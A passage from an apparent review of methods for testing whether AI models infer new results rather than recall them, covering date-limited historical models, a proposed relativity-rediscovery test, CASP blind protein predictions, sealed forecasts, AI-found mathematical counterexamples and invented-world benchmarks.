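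If leaked events are as easy to recall as earlier ones, dividing the two percentages gives a rough estimate of the share of later events that leaked.

| Model | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | Estimated share leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, tuned for conversation | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-1900, tuned for conversation | 13.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
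| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.5% | 0.0% | Unknown |

TypewriterLM leaks more than talkie by this estimate, although its raw percentage is lower. The estimates are based on fewer than ten events per model, so the order could easily be wrong. Lucky guesses inflate the estimates, but the estimates may also miss some leakage, because a leaked event probably appears in only a few documents and is harder to recall. TimeCapsuleLLM, a model of London English from 1800 to 1875, recalled no later events, but it could barely recall earlier ones either, so its perfect score is not evidence that its corpus is free of later text.

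Questions about famous events are also a poor test for leaks in a specialist subject. A tester who plans to ask about a particular discovery should search the training corpus for mentions of it. This is possible when developers release their data, as Luo and colleagues have.

### The cost in ability

The shortage of old text limits these models most. Olmo 3 trained on more than 20 times as many tokens as talkie, and about 100 times as many as the TypewriterLM corpus contains. Luo and colleagues trained on their text about 2.6 times over to get more out of it. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

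The text is also poor, because every page has to be converted from an image by optical character recognition (OCR). In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues trained models on the same old works in different transcriptions. Text from conventional OCR gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of human transcription. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer OCR systems built on language models make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text, which creates another leak. The team is therefore building its own OCR system for historical documents.

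To measure the total loss in performance from training only on old text, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin", a model with the same design and amount of computing, on text from the web. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly at understanding language and working with numbers.

Luo and colleagues tested several models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

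| Model | Parameters | ARC, easier set | ARC, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Modern wording may explain some of the gap. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, which still left Qwen 14 points ahead.

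A recent cutoff seems to reduce performance less than an older one. Gebhart and Funk report that their SciTBERT models generally did better than earlier encoders for scientific text, even with the earliest cutoffs. But the SciTBERT models also have a newer design and different training data. Comparing them with otherwise identical models that have no date limit, as Levine and colleagues did with the modern twin, would isolate the effect of the limit.

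### Programming without computers

Levine and colleagues showed their models, which were trained on text from before 1931, a few short programs in Python, a language from 1991, and asked them to write new ones. Modern models can't be tested for inference this way because they have already seen Python. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, far less than models trained on the web did, and the share grew slowly with model size.

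All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that decodes it by changing one character, a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It is weak evidence, because a model with a 1% chance of making the right change by luck has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The success rate per attempt would be more informative, as would a control problem in which changing the sign gives the wrong answer.

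### The relativity test

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported in February 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a far harder test. He would train a system only on knowledge from up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, by itself. He would count success as artificial general intelligence (AGI). He argues that a general intelligence should be able to do everything the human brain can, whereas today's systems are impressive in some areas but still fail at some simple mathematics.

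The test measures originality better than generality. Nearly every physicist in 1911 had access to the same literature and did not find the theory, so failing the test would not show that a system lacks general intelligence. A system could also pass and still make mistakes on simple problems.

The year matters too, because Einstein had already published the central idea by 1911. In Newton's physics, a body has an inertial mass *m*ᵢ, which resists acceleration, and a gravitational mass *m*g, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. If *g* is the strength of gravity, the body's acceleration *a* follows from

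*m*ᵢ*a* = *m*g*g*.

If a body's inertial and gravitational masses are equal, *a* = *g* whatever the body is made of. Experiments had confirmed this equality to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory did not explain it. In 1907 Einstein realized that the same thing happens inside a box accelerating through empty space. When someone in the box lets go of several objects, the floor comes up to meet them all at once, as if they were falling together. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are physically equivalent within a small region. He published this principle that year and used it in a 1911 paper to predict that gravity bends light.

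A model trained on everything up to 1911 could therefore read the equivalence principle instead of having to invent it. It would still have to realize that gravity is a curvature of space and time, choose the right mathematics and reach the final equations,

*R*ᵢₖ − ½*g*ᵢₖ*R* = −κ*T*ᵢₖ,

in which the left side describes the curvature and the right side describes matter and energy. As a check, the model could calculate the small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, which astronomers had known about since the nineteenth century. To test whether a model can invent the principle as well, the text would have to stop before 1907.

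No existing corpus comes close to covering what was known by 1911. The corpora for talkie and TypewriterLM are almost entirely in English, while Einstein and most of the physicists he was answering wrote in German. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text, though its books include some science.

### A protocol for rediscovery

A May 2026 protocol for an "Einstein Test" is designed to keep hindsight out. Developers first submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen, and supplies all the knowledge that existed before the breakthrough and nothing later. The testers must explain the problem as scientists saw it at the time, without emphasizing facts that only later turned out to be important.

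During the test, experts act as research assistants. If the system requests an experiment that someone could have done in that period, they provide the result. The test ends when the system declares that it has succeeded or given up, or when it insists on a wrong answer. This last rule prevents it from making hundreds of guesses. To pass, it must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

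The protocol does not specify how many breakthroughs a system must rediscover, how much time it gets, or how to keep later text out of the dataset. The last problem may be the hardest, given the leaks in talkie and TypewriterLM. Because the committee chooses discoveries it knows were possible with the evidence of the time, even a perfect result would not show whether the system can recognize which open problems can be solved with the evidence available.

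### Hla's attempt with GPT-1900

Hla has tried a smaller version of this with discoveries from early quantum physics. The model card for one version of the system, mhla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes the task as explaining why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for certain observations. Examples include the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the radiation from hot objects.

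The model had a lot of help. Hla trained GPT-1900 further on physics texts, then on example physics questions and answers, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded its reasoning about such contradictions. The prompts also supplied the observations that had turned out to matter, which Einstein and Max Planck had to pick out from many other puzzles of the time. The protocol tries to prevent this kind of guidance.

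This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. The model card includes neither an explanation of the scale nor a score from before the reinforcement learning, so readers can't tell how much the model improved. Hla also chose the training step with the highest score, so the result is partly luck. Explaining why an old theory fails is also much easier than constructing the new one.

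Because of the reward, a model can also learn to declare the old physics wrong whenever an observation is surprising. N-rays would be a good control. A French physicist reported this new kind of radiation in 1903, and others soon showed that it did not exist. If the model explained N-rays with a new theory as confidently as it did the photoelectric effect, its correct answers would be weak evidence of good judgement.

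### The argument that language models can't make the leap

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity even with everything Einstein knew. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning:

- Deduction applies a known rule to a case and works out the result.
- Induction finds a rule from many cases and their results.
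- Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes a cause or a new rule that would explain it.

Zahavy accepts that models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but argues that neither could have led to general relativity. Induction needs data that the existing theory fails to fit, and Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. The only known exception was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that looks for the simplest fit to its data would probably also have added a planet instead of rebuilding physics. Deduction could not have produced the new principles because it needs them as its starting point.

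According to Zahavy, Einstein found those principles by imagining what a falling person would feel. Language models have no physical experience to draw on, so Zahavy suggests connecting them to world models, which simulate a physical environment and let an agent act in it.

The historical part of this argument is strong. Few measurements pointed to general relativity, so a method that only reduces prediction errors would have had little reason to look for it. But Einstein had another reason to look for a new theory of gravity, because Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance and special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, does not allow this. Zahavy agrees that a model could detect such a conflict in the literature, which narrows the gap between what models can do and what Einstein did.

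The claim that models are "structurally incapable" of the remaining step has less support. Zahavy offers no experiment in which a model tries and fails. Einstein's description of his own thinking shows how one person found the principle, but it doesn't rule out other ways to find it. Old books contain many descriptions of falling bodies and moving carriages, and a model might combine these without having felt anything. Zahavy cites studies from 2024 in which models had trouble with arithmetic. AI systems have since proved famous open problems, though Zahavy would count much of that as deduction and limits the proposal to the physical sciences.

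Hassabis's version of the test, with its 1911 cutoff, could not settle whether Zahavy is right. Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if it started with Einstein's physical assumptions, and the most important of these was in print by 1911. Success with that cutoff would therefore be compatible with Zahavy's view, while success with a cutoff before 1907 would be strong evidence against it.

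### What a small model's result would mean

If a model like GPT-1900 or talkie failed the relativity test, that would be little evidence that language models can't make conceptual leaps. GPT-1900 did no better than chance on the harder school science questions, so it would probably fail either way.

A modern twin can show whether a test is within reach of models of a given size. The tester asks the twin to derive the field equations of general relativity and calculate Mercury's orbit. If the twin fails even though its training data includes many accounts of the theory, a date-limited model of the same size has little chance, and its failure is uninformative. The tester could then switch to easier problems, starting with derivations that were routine before the cutoff and moving on to results that several people found independently soon after it, which were probably easier to reach from what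 was already known.

Success would be much more informative than failure, because a small model with little training would have done what almost every physicist of the time could not. That also makes a leak of later physics the more likely explanation at first. The tester would have to search the corpus for it, examine everything that modern judges contributed to the tuning, and repeat the test with prompts written by someone who knows the physics of the period but not the purpose of the experiment. The most convincing check would be to retrain the model without the suspicious documents, which takes far less computing with a small model than with a large one.

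Partial success is the most likely result and the hardest to interpret. Suppose a model writes that a person in a falling lift would feel no weight. This resembles the equivalence principle, but anyone who had thought about lifts could have written it in 1890. To show that it had inferred the principle, the model would have to draw a consequence that the older physics lacks, such as that clocks run more slowly near a heavy body. The tester would also have to count how often the model draws false consequences.

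## Questions whose answers no archive held

Talkie's training text was supposed to end in 1930, but the model could list New Deal laws, so even a date-limited model may have read the answer to a test question. Testers can avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers nobody had published when the model replied. They can ask the model to predict the results of unpublished work, give it an unsolved problem, or ask it about an invented world with its own laws of nature.

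### Protein structures before their release

Researchers have held blind tests of protein structure prediction every two years since 1994, in a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) describes the latest round. Laboratories told the organizers about structures they expected to make public before September 2026. The organizers released the proteins' amino-acid sequences between late April and the end of July, and research groups submitted predictions. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the parts they judge, then compared the predictions with the experimental structures. The previous round, in 2024, attracted more than 120,000 predictions for over 150 targets.

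CASP depends on secrecy, because a laboratory may already have the answer when the predictions come in. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center, a laboratory can deposit a finished structure in the PDB, which currently withholds it for eight weeks. If CASP accepts the structure as a target, it asks the laboratory to keep any structural information about the protein from the public, but somebody could still show the structure at a conference. The advantage is a short wait for results. The first targets of 2026 came out in the week of 27 April, and the organizers scheduled the results for the end of November, seven months later.

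An unpublished structure can still resemble a published one. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors in 2024 found the overall fold of every protein domain. They could not have copied those structures, but many of the proteins probably had relatives in the PDB. Predictions of how small molecules bind often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially when there were few similar complexes to learn from. For RNA and DNA, deep learning usually did no better than older methods, and both failed badly without related structures. Runs N' Poses showed the same drop in accuracy where similar structures were scarce, so a test with hidden answers still needs a similarity split. The organizers of CASP17 sought targets with few known relatives, such as viral proteins.

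A benchmark of coding agents also suggests how much protein structure predictions depend on known proteins. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) found that agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but much less accurately without them.

CASP17 also included a control for clues in the prompt. For complexes of several protein chains, the organizers first withheld the number of copies of each chain, then released the target again with that information. The change in accuracy shows how much the information helps. A tester working with trials or papers could likewise withhold, then supply, any detail that might reveal the outcome.

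The first reported results are rankings. Mao and Yang (2026), two journalists at the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects the best of their structures. The CASP organizers thought accuracy had reached a plateau in 2024, and a ranking cannot show whether it has risen since.

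### Astronomy questions that must wait until 2031

The 200 questions that Mao froze on 17 August 2026 will take much longer to score. Four automatic generators from the astronomy backtest wrote 50 each, using 9,133 papers from 2015 up to the day of the freeze. Papers from January 2027 to December 2030, which no model that existed in August 2026 can have read, will decide the outcomes.

By 2031 the language models used to generate the questions will be more than four years old, so the scores will be weak evidence about the models then in use. Nobody can enlarge the sample in the meantime. By Miller's formula, 50 questions per generator are just enough to detect a gap like the backtest's (39% of questions answered versus 15%) four times out of five. If the true rates are 27% and 15%, the same chance of detection would require about 180 questions per generator.

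Mao published the questions in full, which creates a small risk that an astronomer will read one and answer it. Publishing only the hashes until 2031 would have prevented this, but outsiders could not then have checked the questions for vagueness.

### Rules for sealing a prediction

A prospective test cannot be repeated if its rules turn out to have a gap, so the tester should settle the following before anyone knows the outcomes:

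1. Find out who already has the answer or will get it early, and ask them to keep it private. Search for talks and posters again before scoring.
2. Save the exact model version, the prompt, any search results and every answer. If the model answers several times, state in advance which answer counts.
3. Fix the scoring rule and the scorer. Mao allows one change, a better set of outcome labels, and will then report the results under both sets.
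4. Collect human forecasts at the same time, since people cannot make honest forecasts once they know the result.
5. Publish a dated hash of the whole file. If the tester seals ten versions and later reveals only the best, the hash alone will not expose it, so the announcement should also state how many files there are.
6. Keep the scorers separate from the predictors.
7. Decide how to treat questions that remain open at the deadline. Dropping them favours a model that does well only on questions that researchers settle quickly.

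### A new answer to an open problem

A tester can pose an unsolved problem without waiting for researchers to solve it, as long as someone can check the model's answer. Two results from 2026 show how much such an answer can establish.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs. Erdős found a rescaled grid with *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many *n*, there is an arrangement with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

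The other result concerns polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches space around each point. If it is a constant other than zero, the map never merges points that are very close together. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that such a map always has a polynomial inverse, so it cannot merge distant points either. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample:

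*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ((1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*).

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Readers can check this by hand. For the second point, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirms the result with a program that checks every logical step.

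Both answers are correct regardless of a judge's opinion, which is a great advantage over labels such as "substantially answered". Recall of a published solution is also very unlikely, because specialists had worked on both problems for decades and would almost certainly have known of one. This argument is weaker for an obscure problem, whose solution may be in a forgotten paper.

### How much was already known

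A model can reach a new answer largely by using old methods. This still counts as inference, which only requires that the training data did not contain the answer, but it affects how far the result is likely to generalize.

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues trace the ingredients of OpenAI's proof. Erdős's grid uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system fixed and used more and more primes, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used ever larger number systems. Number theorists already knew how to construct these systems, and another main step resembles an argument that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes OpenAI's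 Sébastien Bubeck as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

The nine mathematicians who wrote the remarks differ on how hard the combination was to find. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with their expertise would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one, but they had no particular reason to look. Jacob Tsimerman had looked, using number systems of limited size, and failed. He had also thought of letting the size grow but found the idea daunting. He warns that a finished proof always looks obvious.

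Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure this kind of difficulty. Suppose that an expert could reconstruct the proof from a hint that is *k* bits long, plus *t* units of work. The difficulty is then roughly

2ᵏ + *t*,

because someone without the hint could try all 2ᵏ possible hints. With *k* = 5 there are 32, and with *k* = 20 about a million. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize the best known construction, and to use number systems of increasing size. Gowers guesses that the total is fairly short, but calls this wild speculation. The first hint was also worth more than its one bit, since most experts believed the conjecture.

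The origin of the Jacobian counterexample is less clear. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that brute force would be very unlikely to find the counterexample. For three general polynomials of the same degree, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, but the polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

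But *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Van den Essen, 2026) gives a short route to the same map, apart from a rescaling of the coordinates. It starts from *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z* and makes the simplest choice at each step. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 without finding this route, and chose the starting point after seeing Alpöge's map. The derivation therefore shows that the answer needed no advanced theory, but it doesn't show how Claude found it.

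A correct answer also does not show that the model had a general method. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Akhil Mathew, who suggested the problem to Alpöge, as saying that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Other mathematicians soon supplied one. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples, one day after Alpöge's, and Speyer with a geometric explanation, three days later. Gao then extended the explanation to every dimension above two, with Claude's help on the proofs. A tester could check for a general method by asking the model for a related answer that one lucky find would not provide, such as a map that sends five points, rather than three, to the same point.

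### Human guidance and failed attempts

OpenAI says its model was general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no software to guide its search. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the proof in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the explanation. People therefore seem to have guided the model mainly by choosing the problem. Mathematicians later simplified the argument considerably, but the original was valid.

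Less is public about the Jacobian result. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) mentions in a footnote that the prompt included non-mathematical encouragement similar to "keep going" and "believe in yourself". It does not say there whether the prompt also told Claude to look for a counterexample, which would have been a valuable hint by Gowers's measure.

Published successes also leave out the failures. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, notes that the best mathematics by AI working alone has come from running models on whole lists of problems. OpenAI tested its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but the announcement does not include the number it failed to solve. If a model had a 1% chance of solving any one problem, it would have a 95% chance of solving at least one on a list of 300. Readers who saw only that success would greatly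 overestimate the model, even though the solution was correct. OpenAI did measure how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing. Those results are informative about that problem, but the company chose it because a model had already solved it.

In August 2026 Anthropic gave a fuller count of the attempts behind a different result. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function connected with prime numbers all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. A second attempt used about 60 copies of Claude. Two developed the main ideas, and 30 tried but found nothing new. This attempt produced a proof that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line, up from 41.6%. Such a count shows readers how much searching a success required, and every claim about an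 open problem should include one.

### When the earlier work is unpublished

A search of the literature cannot show that a result is new to everyone. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported for CNN that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

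There are at least three possible explanations. The team's conversations could have entered Claude's training data. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Irish Times, reports that Anthropic denies training Claude on user transcripts and says its biology team cannot read them. People at Anthropic could also have steered the search. Mestre thought it more likely that they had guided it more than the company suggested, but did not allege deliberate copying. Finally, both groups could have found the same pattern independently in the DNA data.

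If the last explanation is right, the agents inferred the result even though they were not the first to find it. The evidence in the dispute is mostly about who found it first. Dated files from Copenhagen could prove that the team had the result earlier. To find out whether the agents worked it out themselves, an outsider would need their full prompts and logs, and a way to verify what was in the training data. The finding is also harder to evaluate than a polynomial map, because as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do.

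### Worlds with different laws

A tester can make up the facts so that the model can't have seen the answer in any source, published or unpublished. In an invented world, a program simulates nature with altered laws, which the model has to discover by experiment.

Suppose the force between two objects falls with the cube of the distance, instead of with the square as gravity does. Doubling the distance then makes the force eight times weaker, but a model that relies on memory will predict that it becomes four times weaker. Because memory leads to this specific wrong answer, even the model's mistakes help the tester see whether it is inferring or remembering.

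*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes tests of this kind. Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built Albert, a system that divides scientific work among several AI agents. One makes the first observations, another proposes hypotheses, and a third operates simulated instruments. Two more manage the project and summarize its records. Rowstron and Chadha ran Albert with different language models in five worlds, each with hidden laws unlike Earth's. The worlds covered chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference.

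The newer models did much better than those from six months earlier, but success varied between models and between worlds. ARIA's announcement gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how often Albert found a complete law rather than only part of one.

A separate test asked Albert to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible alloy. Every experiment had a cost, and Albert had to decide when to stop. There are 9,880 ways to choose three compounds from 40, even before varying the proportions, so trying every mixture would be expensive. Rowstron and Chadha compared four designs, from one that simply used the instruments to one that could write its own optimization programs and keep a long-term memory of strategies. The more complex designs brought almost no automatic benefit, which suggests that performance depended mainly on the language model, at least in this task.

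Success in such a world is good evidence that a system can learn an unfamiliar rule from its own experiments. It is weaker evidence that the system can do real science. The designers know that a law exists and that the instruments can reveal it, while a real researcher may spend years on an effect that turns out to be a fault in the equipment. Designers also tend to invent laws from familiar mathematics. An inverse-cube force is in many textbooks, so a model might find it by trying a short list of standard formulas.

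Failure is also hard to interpret, because an expectation that is sensible in the real world, such as gravity following an inverse-square law, can lead to wrong answers in an invented one. A useful control is a second invented world with the same instruments and ordinary laws. If a model succeeds 90% of the time there and 40% of the time under the altered laws, memory may account for much of the difference, provided that the altered laws are no harder to detect.

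*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, uses a weaker version of this idea. It restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and asks models to solve them. The real solutions are still in the training data, so a model may recognize a discovery despite the new wording.

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Could the model have read the answer? | Realism | Time to a score | Number of items |
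|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective test | No, if everyone who has the answer keeps it private | High | Seven months for CASP17, over four years for the astronomy questions | Often one or two hundred |
| Open problem | Very unlikely for a famous problem, harder to exclude if others have unpublished work | High, but limited to answers that someone can check | Minutes to months after the model answers, which it may never do | Few successes, and often an unknown number of failures |
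| Invented world | No, though the law may resemble a familiar one | Low | Probably hours or days | As many as the designers can generate |

A tester who wants to compare two models this month can use invented worlds, the only one of these designs that can quickly supply the about 1,500 items needed to detect a five-point difference. The items have to differ in their laws, not just their numbers, or a model that solves one will solve them all. For a laboratory deciding whether to trust a model's forecasts, a prospective test in its own field is worth the wait, which CASP shows can be short if the experiments are nearly finished. Open problems are best for finding out whether a model can ever produce a result that experts could not, because one verified success is enough to show that it can.
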